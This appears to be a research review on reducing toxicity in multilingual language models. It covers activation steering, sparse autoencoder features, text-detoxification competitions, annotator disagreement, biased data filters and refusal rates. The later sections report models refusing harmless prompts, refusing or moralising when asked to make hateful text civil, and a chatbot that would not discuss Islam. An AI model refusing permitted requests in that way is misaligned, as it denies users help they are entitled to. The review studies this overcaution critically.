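The paper calls its subspace "global" because the layers of a model share it. The tests were in English, so they do not show that languages share it too. Adapting the method to Hausa would require a list of bad words in Hausa or another way to rank directions, and probably several hundred sentence pairs. With 50 English pairs, toxicity in Qwen3 8B fell only to 0.428.

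### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into features. Its encoder converts the activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each nonzero number. Each position in the list is a feature, and some features respond mainly to recognisable things, such as swearing. Developers can inspect a feature before they suppress it, which is harder with a direction taken directly from a probe.

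Goyal, Rathi and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 Small and a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model in *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025). They ran profane and derogatory terms through each autoencoder, noted which features activated, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand, leaving three to eight per layer. Setting these features to zero lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma.

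Subtracting a feature's direction from the activations of all tokens had a stronger effect. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, and its fluency stayed about the same. At high strengths, GPT-2's toxicity fell almost to zero, but nearly all its text became incoherent. Its results on standard knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed even then, so developers can't rely on such tests to show that an edited model still writes well.

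Goyal and colleagues also tried subtracting the direction only when the input contained a token that activated a toxic feature, or only at those tokens. Both versions kept more of GPT-2's text at least partly coherent but removed less toxicity from it.

When Goyal and colleagues replaced Gemma's 16,000-feature autoencoder with one of 65,000 features, toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average, because the larger autoencoder split a broad toxic feature into several narrow ones. Subtracting the sum of these narrow features reduced the difference to 0.01. A large autoencoder could also split a feature by language, so that suppressing the English part would leave the Hindi part active. They tested only English, so they could not have observed this.

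### Multilingual tests in 2026

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) compares toxic features across 13 languages, including English, French, Amharic and Tatar. For each language, the researchers used 4,000 labelled texts to find the features that were active more often in toxic texts than in harmless ones. They classified new texts as toxic if any of the selected features was active on any token. In English, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 with two Qwen3 models. Half the test texts were toxic, so labelling every text toxic would have scored 0.67.

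Each language's ten most toxic features overlapped most between European languages and much less between distant ones, with the greatest overlap in the middle layers. The team concludes that toxic features are "neither fully language-agnostic nor purely language-specific". Features found in English still detected toxicity well in many of the other languages, especially in the larger model. Features can transfer even when the top tens overlap little, because an English feature that ranks fifteenth in Hindi can still detect Hindi insults. However, the test covered only detection, and suppressing those features might not make the model's Hindi less toxic.

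In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) machine-translated harmful and harmless English texts into six other languages and looked for neurons that were active almost only on the harmful texts in all seven languages. Their system monitors these neurons as the model writes. If their average activation exceeds a threshold that 99% of harmless texts stay below, the system weakens the neurons and adds a direction that leads towards harmless text. If the activation stays high for too many steps, the system replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

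The paper measures "aggression" as unsafe answers to harmful questions, so its results provide little evidence about rudeness. An automatic judge scored the harmfulness of each answer, adjusted for length. For the base version of Llama 3.1, the edit improved this score by 0.43 in English, 0.20 in Spanish and 0.13 in Japanese. The score also improved in two languages that the researchers had not used to find the neurons, by 0.21 in Portuguese but only 0.05 in Arabic. In six of the seven models, the score improved most in English. Part of the gap could come from the judge, which may detect harm less reliably in other languages.

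People also compared 70 pairs of answers, ten per language, from the edited Llama model and from one with a safety instruction in its prompt. They judged the edited model's answer at least as safe in 76% of pairs and at least as coherent in 66%. The coherence figure was only 40% in Italian, but ten pairs are too few to show that the edited model did worse in Italian than in other languages.

### Is one direction enough for every language?

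A single edit may reduce toxicity in all of a model's languages. Multilingual models give similar vectors to words with similar uses, so toxic text should lie in about the same direction in each language. Developers could then use plentiful English data to find that direction and remove it for every language, including those without labeled toxicity data. Evidence from neurons in mGPT and from the transfer of English features in Qwen3 supports this argument.

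How well subtracting the English toxicity direction works in another language depends on how closely the two languages' toxicity directions match. Suppose the cosine between the Hindi and English directions is c, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Subtracting the English direction removes a share c² of the Hindi toxicity, which is 81% at a cosine of 0.9, 25% at 0.5, and only 9% at 0.3. An edit that works perfectly in English can therefore fail in a language whose direction is moderately different. An English probe might still rank Hindi comments by toxicity fairly well at a cosine of 0.5, so good detection does not guarantee good removal.

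Editing can also bring languages closer together. In *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found neurons that identify a language, such as Spanish, in three multilingual models and set them to their usual level for that language. The average distance between the vectors of 22 languages fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in an Aya model and from 0.85 to 0.56 in PolyLM. Sentences became easier to match to their translations in many language pairs, including some that did not involve the chosen language. This might help a toxic direction transfer between languages, but Sundar and colleagues did not measure toxicity. Their edit raised perplexity, and it moved all the languages into a different region of the vector space, so a probe trained on the original model might no longer work.

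Another problem is that a toxic direction can include things that are not toxic. Of the 36 mGPT neurons, one promotes words for women and girls in several languages, and others promote "lesbian" and "gay" together with pornographic terms. Another promotes words such as "dreams", "love" and "magic". Lowering the activation of these neurons could make the model less likely to write about women or gay people, or to express affection. Dan and colleagues warn that toxic directions mix toxicity with sentiment, intensity and identity. In *SEDATE*, summaries of news articles lost up to 7.6 points on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Basu and colleagues attribute this to reports of violence and crime activating the monitored neurons.

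Removing more directions would cover more languages but reduce fluency. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, removing larger subspaces lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity. The damage may be worse in low-resource languages, where Dan and colleagues expect edited models to drift towards generic or English-like text because the models represent those languages less distinctly.

Subtracting a toxicity direction would not help with an insult that the model doesn't represent as toxic, even if all languages shared that direction perfectly. If a model represents the Dutch "krijg de tering" as a remark about tuberculosis, its activation has little toxicity to subtract. The insult would not trigger the fixed refusal in *SEDATE* either, because that refusal depends on the monitored neurons responding.

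Before editing a model, developers can check whether an English detoxification edit is likely to work in Dutch. If an English probe scores Dutch insults higher than harmless Dutch sentences about disease, the model probably represents the insults as toxic. Developers can then compute a toxic direction from Dutch sentences and compare it with the English one. If the two are close, the English edit is a reasonable starting point. If they are far apart, developers can remove both and have Dutch speakers judge the resulting text for toxicity and fluency. If the probe doesn't separate the insults from the sentences about disease, the model may first need training on Dutch examples.

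## Rewriting toxic text in neutral words

Text detoxification rewrites an existing toxic sentence, whether a person or a model wrote it. Tuning, steering and editing instead change what a model will write.

A forum can block an abusive comment instead of rewriting it, but then nobody learns what the writer wanted to say. Masking the offensive words with asterisks keeps more of the message, but readers can usually guess the hidden words. *Team Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Nuthakki, Teja and Mishra, 2025) gives an example where masking leaves a gap at the end of "do people actually believe this shit", while the system's rewrite ends in "nonsense".

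The rewrite is still scornful, but it counts as a success because researchers in this field define toxicity mainly by vocabulary. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) limits toxicity to vulgar or profane language and excludes hateful messages that directly insult people or groups. This definition covers "You jammy bastard, you got the job!" but not a politely worded slight.

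### What a rewrite can save

"You idiots lost my parcel twice" is easy to rewrite as "You lost my parcel twice," which keeps every fact the company needs and removes only some of the anger.

Arguably, no rewrite of a sentence that expresses only contempt can be both neutral and faithful. An example is "Those people are vermin", said of an ethnic group. "I dislike those people" is milder but still hostile, and "Those people live here" is neutral but means something else. Replacing a slur doesn't solve this problem. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez et al., 2026) reproduces a German training example that uses a slur to remark that there is no black person in sight. The human rewrite replaces the slur but keeps the remark. If the writer was pleased that no black person was in sight, the rewrite is just as racist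 as the original and harder for a detector to catch.

Rewriting a threat in neutral words can be dangerous. "Come on Saturday and I'll smash your teeth in" could become "It would be better if you didn't come on Saturday", which sounds like friendly advice, so the person threatened loses a warning they need. A system should send threats to a moderator instead of rewriting them. The standard test data can't show whether systems would do this, because researchers selected it for vulgar words rather than threats.

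Annotators find many toxic sentences impossible to rewrite. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024), annotators rewrote about a third of the candidate sentences in German and Amharic, 43% in Hindi, 56% in Arabic and nearly three quarters in Chinese. The Chinese share is high partly because the team had already discarded comments made up mostly of toxic words. These shares are only a rough measure of how many toxic sentences can be rewritten, since some of the rejected sentences were not toxic.

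### Human and synthetic pairs

Systems learn the task from parallel data, which pairs toxic sentences with neutral rewrites. ParaDetox, an English collection that Logacheva and colleagues released in 2022, established the usual procedure for collecting these pairs. Crowd workers rewrite a sentence politely or skip it. In separate tasks, workers check whether the two versions mean the same thing and whether the rewrite is still offensive.

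Researchers again used crowd workers for Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, but used small teams of annotators for German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese. English has nearly 12,000 training pairs and Russian has 8,500, but the other seven languages have only 1,000 pairs each, including those for testing. In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) added 600 test pairs each for Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish.

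Many of these rewrites reflect one person's choices. For example, a single graduate student wrote all the Japanese ones. The student rewrote only 600 of the 3,488 sentences considered, mostly because the others were toxic throughout. In Hebrew, a language model drafted the rewrites and people corrected them. The French team also tried model drafts but found that the drafts biased the results, so a person wrote every sentence.

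Developers can also make synthetic pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. Sushko (2024) trained a model on human-written pairs and had it rewrite toxic sentences that had no neutral version. Software then filtered the results by toxicity score and similarity in meaning to the original. The remaining pairs helped train a new model. Because a classifier assigns the toxicity scores, an insult it misses can survive in the neutral half of a pair.

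Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, made pairs of neutral and toxic sentences by inserting toxic words into templates. This takes little effort, but a model can correct such a sentence just by deleting the added word, so it learns little about rephrasing.

SynthDetoxM is a collection of synthetic pairs. A team in the 2025 competition trained its system on SynthDetoxM, human pairs, and more synthetic pairs made with the same pipeline. The system averaged 0.628 on the competition's combined score across the nine languages with human training pairs, compared with 0.675 for a model from the year before. The two systems also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against synthetic data.

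### Multiplying neutrality, similarity and fluency

The combined score for a rewrite is

J = neutrality × similarity × fluency

where each part runs from 0 to 1. A toxicity classifier supplies the neutrality score. Similarity compares the vectors that a multilingual encoder gives the two sentences. Fluency measures how natural the rewrite is, though the 2024 competition used its overlap with a human rewrite instead. A system's result is the average of J over all sentences.

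If a system copies its input, the output has the same meaning and is just as fluent, but it is still toxic, so it scores 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. An average of the three parts would have given it 0.67. If a system answers every comment with "I would like to share my opinion", the reply is neutral and fluent but has little to do with the input, so it scores about 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

That score is too high for a system whose output doesn't depend on the input. A rewrite that keeps all the facts but leaves in one mild insult might score only 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. The softened threat could score much higher than both, perhaps 0.95 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.67, because no part of the score measures whether the reader still understands the danger.

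Multiplying the scores also means that one wrong score can give a good rewrite a low overall score. El Attar and colleagues found that "Planet earth is crazy." scored 0.0014, although it differed from the human rewrite only by a full stop. Its similarity and overlap scores should have been high, so the classifier probably rated the harmless word "crazy" as toxic.

### The 2024 competition

TextDetox is a shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same test set. The 2024 edition covered nine languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. The organisers provided four baselines: copying the input; deleting words on a list; translating the input into English, rewriting it and translating it back; and rewriting it with a fine-tuned version of the multilingual model mT5.

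Team SmurfCat won the automatic ranking with a score of 0.523, using a tuned version of mT0-XL, which is related to the mT5 baseline and about the same size. The baseline scored 0.315, word deletion 0.302 and back-translation 0.205. Translation helps a detector in many languages, but back-translation requires the sentence to stay intact through two translations.

Crowd workers then judged 100 sentences per language, and their judgments decided the final ranking. The winning system scored 0.774, after coming sixth in the automatic ranking. It used a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, except in Amharic. Human rewrites scored 0.851. Word deletion scored 0.560, slightly above the mT5 baseline at 0.541.

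Overall, the automatic score ranked systems much as people did. For the 18 entries that covered all nine languages, including baselines, the rank correlation between the published automatic and human averages is 0.89, but in Chinese it is only 0.25. The system that people rated highest in Chinese scored 0.838 with them but 0.086 automatically, and even the human rewrites scored only 0.201 automatically. A developer could therefore have used the automatic score to choose a multilingual system in 2024, but not to choose one for Chinese.

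In English, Spanish, German, Arabic and Russian, the crowd workers rated at least one system's rewrites higher than the human ones. The comparison favored the systems, because people had written some of the human rewrites quickly, for pay, and the best of many systems was compared with a single set of references.

### Fifteen languages in 2025

The 2025 edition added Hinglish and the five other new languages, for which the organisers provided no training pairs. They also revised the scoring, so the new scores can't be compared with those from 2024. Similarity now took the human rewrite into account, and fluency came from xCOMET, a model built to grade translations.

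The table shows automatic scores for copying, two baselines, the winning system (GemDetox) and human rewrites. The GPT-4 baseline, now an old model, received only instructions. The mT0 baseline is SmurfCat's model from the year before.

| Language | Copy | GPT-4 | mT0 | GemDetox | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With training pairs** | | | | | |
| Amharic | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.446 | 0.742 |
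| Arabic | 0.564 | 0.603 | 0.715 | 0.718 | 0.869 |
| Chinese | 0.477 | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.618 | 0.850 |
| English | 0.353 | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.734 | 0.822 |
| German | 0.572 | 0.728 | 0.757 | 0.798 | 0.936 |
| Hindi | 0.417 | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.619 | 0.841 |
| Russian | 0.424 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.867 |
| Spanish | 0.566 | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.686 | 0.863 |
| Ukrainian | 0.442 | 0.747 | 0.770 | 0.799 | 0.899 |
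| **Without training pairs** | | | | | |
| French | 0.447 | 0.780 | 0.760 | 0.802 | 0.905 |
| Hebrew | 0.425 | 0.513 | 0.415 | 0.531 | 0.772 |
| Hinglish | 0.419 | 0.333 | 0.351 | 0.511 | 0.781 |
| Italian | 0.653 | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.918 |
| Japanese | 0.440 | 0.637 | 0.582 | 0.674 | 0.884 |
| Tatar | 0.510 | 0.468 | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.825 |

Copying the toxic text unchanged scored about 0.48 on average. The copies received between 0.52 and 0.74 for neutrality, possibly in part because the scoring compares each text with a human rewrite. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) gives a formula in which any text no more neutral than the human version passes this comparison, so a copied insult would get about half marks. The organisers describe the rule differently.

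The baseline for judging each system should be the score for copying the toxic text unchanged, not 0. In the languages with training pairs, GemDetox averaged 0.685, a little over halfway from the score for copying to the score for human rewrites. GemDetox scored lower than copying in Amharic, and GPT-4 did so in Amharic, Tatar and Hinglish.

The mT0 baseline's average fell from 0.675 in languages with training pairs to 0.572 in languages without them, while GemDetox's fell only from 0.685 to 0.643. French and Italian remained easy, probably because mT0 was trained on Spanish pairs and larger models were trained on a lot of text in both languages. In Tatar, a team that combined mT0 with word replacement scored 0.617, compared with 0.556 for GemDetox.

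In 2025, instead of repeating the human evaluation, the organisers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the 2024 human judgments and used it to evaluate toxicity and meaning in 100 sentences per language. They kept xCOMET for fluency because no language model they tried had a correlation above 0.35 with human fluency judgments. Dang and D'Elia say xCOMET agrees almost perfectly with human judgments, but the organisers' overview gives no figure for this agreement.

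MetaDetox, a system that prompts DeepSeek models without further training, scored highest with this judge in the nine languages with training pairs. It averaged 0.812, compared with 0.822 for the human rewrites. Some systems again beat the human rewrites, most clearly in Hebrew, where the best system scored 0.681 and the human rewrites 0.528. The judge often marked the human rewrites as failing to preserve the meaning. Either the model-drafted references are poor or the judge is unreliable in Hebrew, which was absent from its training data, so this result is not good evidence that machines rewrite Hebrew better than people.

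TextDetox's *Multilingual Text Detoxification* page on GitHub lists materials for the 2024 and 2025 tasks, along with a 2026 paper on evaluating rewrites in nine languages.

### How GemDetox works

GemDetox is based on Gemma 3, an open Google model, in the version with 12 billion parameters. Dang and D'Elia built and ran it in six steps:

1. They machine-translated the 3,600 human training pairs into the six languages that had none, and filtered out bad or nearly identical pairs.
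2. They trained adapters on all 15 languages, then continued with only the six new ones.
3. They used the resulting model to rewrite more toxic sentences, filtered these pairs and trained on them as well.
4. For each sentence to be rewritten, software finds any listed toxic words and retrieves the three most similar toxic sentences in the same language, with their rewrites.
5. A prompt in that language tells the model to identify the toxic parts, work out the content, rewrite it neutrally and check the result.
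6. The model writes three candidates, and software keeps the one with the highest combined score, calculated using a human rewrite.

The last step would be impossible on a real forum, where nobody has already rewritten the comment. How it worked in the competition is also unclear, since the organisers had released only the toxic sentence from each test pair. If the developers did have references for the test sentences, GemDetox's scores are higher than users could expect.

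In Dang and D'Elia's experiments, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the smaller model's score by 0.022 in the languages with training pairs and lowered it by 0.015 in the others. Step-by-step instructions added 0.007 to the score of the larger model, which has 12 billion parameters, three times as many. Dang and D'Elia attribute gains of 0.081 to the examples and 0.088 to the instructions, but both figures compare the larger model with the smaller one without examples, so they include the effect of model size. The two later rounds of training helped more than either prompt change, raising the average in the six new languages from 0.592 to 0.642.

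The developers also read 150 outputs per language. About 30% of the Amharic outputs were ungrammatical or meaningless, which fits the low score. In Spanish, the system missed "vale pico", a vulgar South American expression for "worthless". In French, it replaced a sexist insult with "idiots", which is milder but still an insult.

### Adding toxic words to the prompt

Without training the model further, a developer can look up the toxic words in a sentence and list them in the prompt. El Attar and colleagues tested this in the 15 languages of the 2025 competition. Their scores are lower than those in the table above because they used the older formula, which takes overlap with a human rewrite as a proxy for fluency.

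| Model | Plain instruction | Toxic words named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| mT5, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Aya 101, fine-tuned with adapters | 0.42 | 0.45 |

All four models improved, but the word list may not account for all of the improvement. The plain prompt included only an instruction to detoxify the sentence, while the longer one also included an instruction to keep the meaning and style. With the longer prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's rewrites were closer to the originals (similarity rose from 0.74 to 0.85) but more toxic (neutrality fell from 0.82 to 0.74), and its combined score still went up. A test with the same instruction about meaning in both prompts would show how much the word list helps.

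Naming the listed words also helped the Aya model in the six languages without training pairs, raising its average score from 0.37 to 0.40. However, the lists range from 141,000 entries in Russian to 133 in Hindi, where naming the words slightly lowered Aya's score. Hinglish remained difficult, probably in part because its spelling varies so much that many insults do not match the list.

Marking the words does not always help. Lai-Lopez and colleagues trained the mT0 baseline further and tagged listed words in the input. If a classifier still rated an output as toxic, they sent it through the model again. Their system scored lower than the unmodified baseline in all nine languages with training pairs. In English, neutrality was almost unchanged at 0.92, but similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.82.

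## Disagreement about offence and the suppression of legitimate speech

Word lists, classifiers, tuned models and rewriting systems all depend on people's judgements of what is offensive. People often disagree, and a system built on one group's judgements can suppress another group's ordinary speech. Researchers call several of the resulting problems "bias", although the problems have different causes and need different remedies.

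### Three problems called bias

Annotators can disagree even when they share a language and a country. Suppose two Germans label a post that calls people on benefits "Sozialschmarotzer" ("welfare parasites"). Both understand the post, but one considers it harsh political comment and the other considers it abuse.

Norms also differ between communities. Calling someone a dog is an insult in Urdu, as annotators discussed in their training for *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), but in English "you lucky dog" is friendly. Urdu and English speakers could therefore label a literal translation differently, even if each group agrees internally about the word.

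A detector can also flag text because of a surface feature, such as a word that often appears in toxic text but is not toxic itself. Hartmann and colleagues recall that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. Almost nobody who understands the sentence would call it toxic, so the score is an error.

Adding harmless sentences to the training data, as Jigsaw did, can correct such an error. An Urdu detector needs labels from Urdu speakers. Neither remedy would make the two Germans agree, so the developers must choose one German's label or keep both.

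### How beliefs change labels

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studied how Americans' identities and beliefs affect how they label toxic language. In one experiment, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without rude words, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in African-American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swear words that did not refer to any group.

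People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. People who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm rated the posts as more racist, and this correlation was almost as strong (0.53). Race mattered less, with Black participants giving the prejudiced posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale of offensiveness and white participants 3.59.

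The evidence on dialect is weaker. People with more racist beliefs rated the dialect posts as more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. Conservatives found the dialect posts somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Black and white participants did not differ in their ratings of these posts, which surprised the researchers. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore not be enough to correct the labels.

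Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective API's scores. For the prejudiced posts, the scores correlated better with the ratings of people who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who held fewer (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this analysis a pilot.

The participants gave their own opinions, whereas many projects ask annotators to apply a detailed definition. A definition may not improve agreement much. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites work on German hate speech in which annotators agreed poorly even with detailed guidelines.

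### What a majority vote hides

Most datasets reduce several ratings to one label, usually by majority vote. In HateXplain, a widely used English dataset, annotators choose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of posts whose final label was "offensive", 50.5% of those labelled "hate speech" and 35.5% of those labelled "normal".

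The paper interprets this pattern as a disagreement about values at the boundary between hate and offence. That is plausible, but "offensive" is also the middle category, so annotators can choose a label on either side of it. Carelessness alone would therefore cause some extra disagreement there, even among annotators who shared the same values.

Majority voting hurts small groups most. Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a minority, and they all recognise a phrase as abusive when nobody else does. If three randomly chosen annotators rate each post, the chance that at least two of them recognise the abuse is only 2.8%. With five annotators, the chance of a majority falls to 0.9%. Assigning more annotators from the same pool to each post therefore makes the label more stable but less likely to reflect what the minority knows.

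### Differences between countries and within them

Recent studies suggest that collecting separate labels in each country, to account for differences in norms between communities, would still leave a lot of disagreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labelled tweets from several English-speaking countries as hateful, offensive or neutral. Agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.50 to 0.64 within the country samples, which is moderate at best.

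*Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) compared annotators from the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, South Africa and Singapore. Singaporeans agreed with one another less often than they agreed with Americans. Singapore has several large ethnic and religious groups, so nationality may be a poor guide to an annotator's norms there.

Even a single language can vary by city. For *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test set for Southeast Asian languages, annotators from the Indonesian cities of Jakarta and Surabaya reviewed sentences built from templates. They sometimes disagreed about ordinary wording, which could sound too formal in Jakarta but not in Surabaya. They also reported that some insults do not translate, and that sentences about the government evoked different feelings depending on the group named.

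### How detoxification harmed dialect speakers

When annotators misjudge text, a detector trained on their labels can learn to react to surface features. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, showed possible consequences of using such labels to detoxify a model. They applied four methods to GPT-2, now long outdated: the steering methods PPLM and GeDi, further training on clean comments, and output filtering, in which the model generates ten continuations and a classifier picks the least toxic.

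The researchers measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African-American English and on versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. They also measured it on harmless tweets that mention minorities using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets mentioning minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on the White-Aligned versions. With GeDi at a high strength, it was almost 400 times as high.

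Crowd workers then compared continuations from GPT-2 and from the detoxified versions, using 50 prompts in each variety of English. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the quality of the writing fell more after dialect prompts than after White-Aligned ones. Continuations from every detoxified version tended to go off topic. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after dialect prompts as after White-Aligned ones.

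Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods learned from. Crowd workers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack. A method trained on these labels therefore avoids the dialect and words for minorities as well as insults. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels.

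A dialect speaker who uses such a model may have to switch to standard English to get a sensible answer. Users can also be harmed when a chatbot won't discuss certain topics. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could talk about Christianity but not Islam.

### Who disappears from filtered training data

Pretraining filters can also remove text about particular groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of English web pages, each with about 103,000 pages. Software found mentions of people by name and looked up their gender and origin in a database. Each sample contained about 128,000 such mentions, and the table shows the share that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" refers to people from formerly colonised countries and to related minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

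| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity list used for C4, a web collection | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
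| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible. The obscenity list and two of the classifiers removed a clearly larger share of the mentions of women than of men. With Perspective, the gap between Western women and Western men is about four mentions per sample, too small to support any conclusion.

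Even the larger gaps hardly change the overall balance. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the obscenity list is applied. Their underrepresentation comes far more from the web text itself than from the filter. The two similarity filters raise women's share but are poor at removing toxicity. The Wikipedia filter kept 90.5% of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful.

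Developers probably want some of the removals. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor. Others are errors, since the phrases that HateBase matched most often include "married to". The study covers only English and only people well known enough to be in the database, so it can't show how much text by dialect speakers a filter removes, or what it removes in Hausa.

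Outsiders can't easily check the filters used to build current models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. They found that the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 described no strategy for filtering harmful text.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

When chatbots suppress legitimate speech, they often do so by refusing harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* measured this with harmless prompts that each closely resemble a harmful one. The table shows the share of these prompts that three models refused in six of the languages tested, and the share refused after multilingual safety training where available.

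| Model | Amharic | Arabic | Basque | Chinese | Czech | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | 6.5% | 44.8% | 13.5% | 10.2% | 47.9% | 38.9% |
| Apertus | 14.3% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 8.6% | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| Apertus after safety training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama | 25.0% | 7.1% | 22.0% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama after safety training | 0.0% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

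No single language has the highest refusal rate on harmless prompts for all three models. Olmo refused almost half of these prompts in Czech but few in Amharic, perhaps because it processed Amharic too poorly to detect the suspicious words. The improvement after training suggests that safety training need not make a model refuse more harmless requests. However, the improvement may be smaller on requests that people write themselves if the training examples resembled the test prompts.

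Other results from 2026 do not show a consistent language gap either. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, both in English and in six African languages. The clearer difference was that they gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the African languages. *PowerBench* cites a study in which one of two models refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili.

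The wording of a request can affect refusal more than its language does. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) gave small models harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Depending on the topic, Llama 3.1 8B refused 9–35% of them in French and 6–33% in German. When the prompt began by placing the request in a supreme court, the rates rose to 33–62% in French and 40–61% in German. Qwen 3 refused almost nothing in either language.

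All these prompts resemble harmful requests, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse everyday questions. *HealMed* (2026) put ordinary medical questions to models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them overall and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Refusals also interfere with rewriting toxic text. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine mostly older models to make hateful or offensive English texts civil. Depending on the model and dataset, the models refused or added unwanted moral advice in about 3% to 32% of cases. They refused disproportionately often when the text attacked people's nationality or religion. Attacks on nationality made up 1.63 times as large a share of the refusals as of the original texts, and attacks on religion 1.49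 times.

In a smaller test in five other languages, Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Each language had its own dataset, so differences between the texts may explain part of the gap. The researchers also suspect that the models often failed to recognise the Chinese texts as hateful, which would mean that the low rate doesn't reflect better judgement.

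### One worldwide standard or many local ones

Supporters of one worldwide standard for toxicity can argue that it would protect speakers of all languages equally. A Hausa speaker has as much reason as an English speaker to want a chatbot that does not insult them. A common standard would also let researchers compare models across languages, and companies could not excuse abuse as local custom.

But somebody has to write the standard, and Dan and colleagues point out that much of the existing safety data comes from English. National rules also conflict. *MFTCXplain* (2025) notes that the United States protects most hate speech, while Germany bans some of it. A company could satisfy both countries by following the stricter rule everywhere, but doing this for every country would mean applying Turkey's ban on insulting the president to users in Germany and the United States.

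Supporters of local standards argue that a community's members know best what its words mean. An outsider may miss the insult in an Urdu sentence about dogs. Outsiders may also flag a reclaimed slur used among friends, so imported norms can suppress speech by the people they are meant to protect.

The most serious problem with local standards is that a local majority may accept abuse of a minority. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) examined online comments in Singapore in English, Chinese and Malay. Users amplified hateful comments less than neutral ones overall, but they favoured hate against immigrants. If the most popular view set the standard there, immigrants could lose protection. The American experiments raise the same concern, since the people with the most racist beliefs were the least likely to call prejudiced posts racist.

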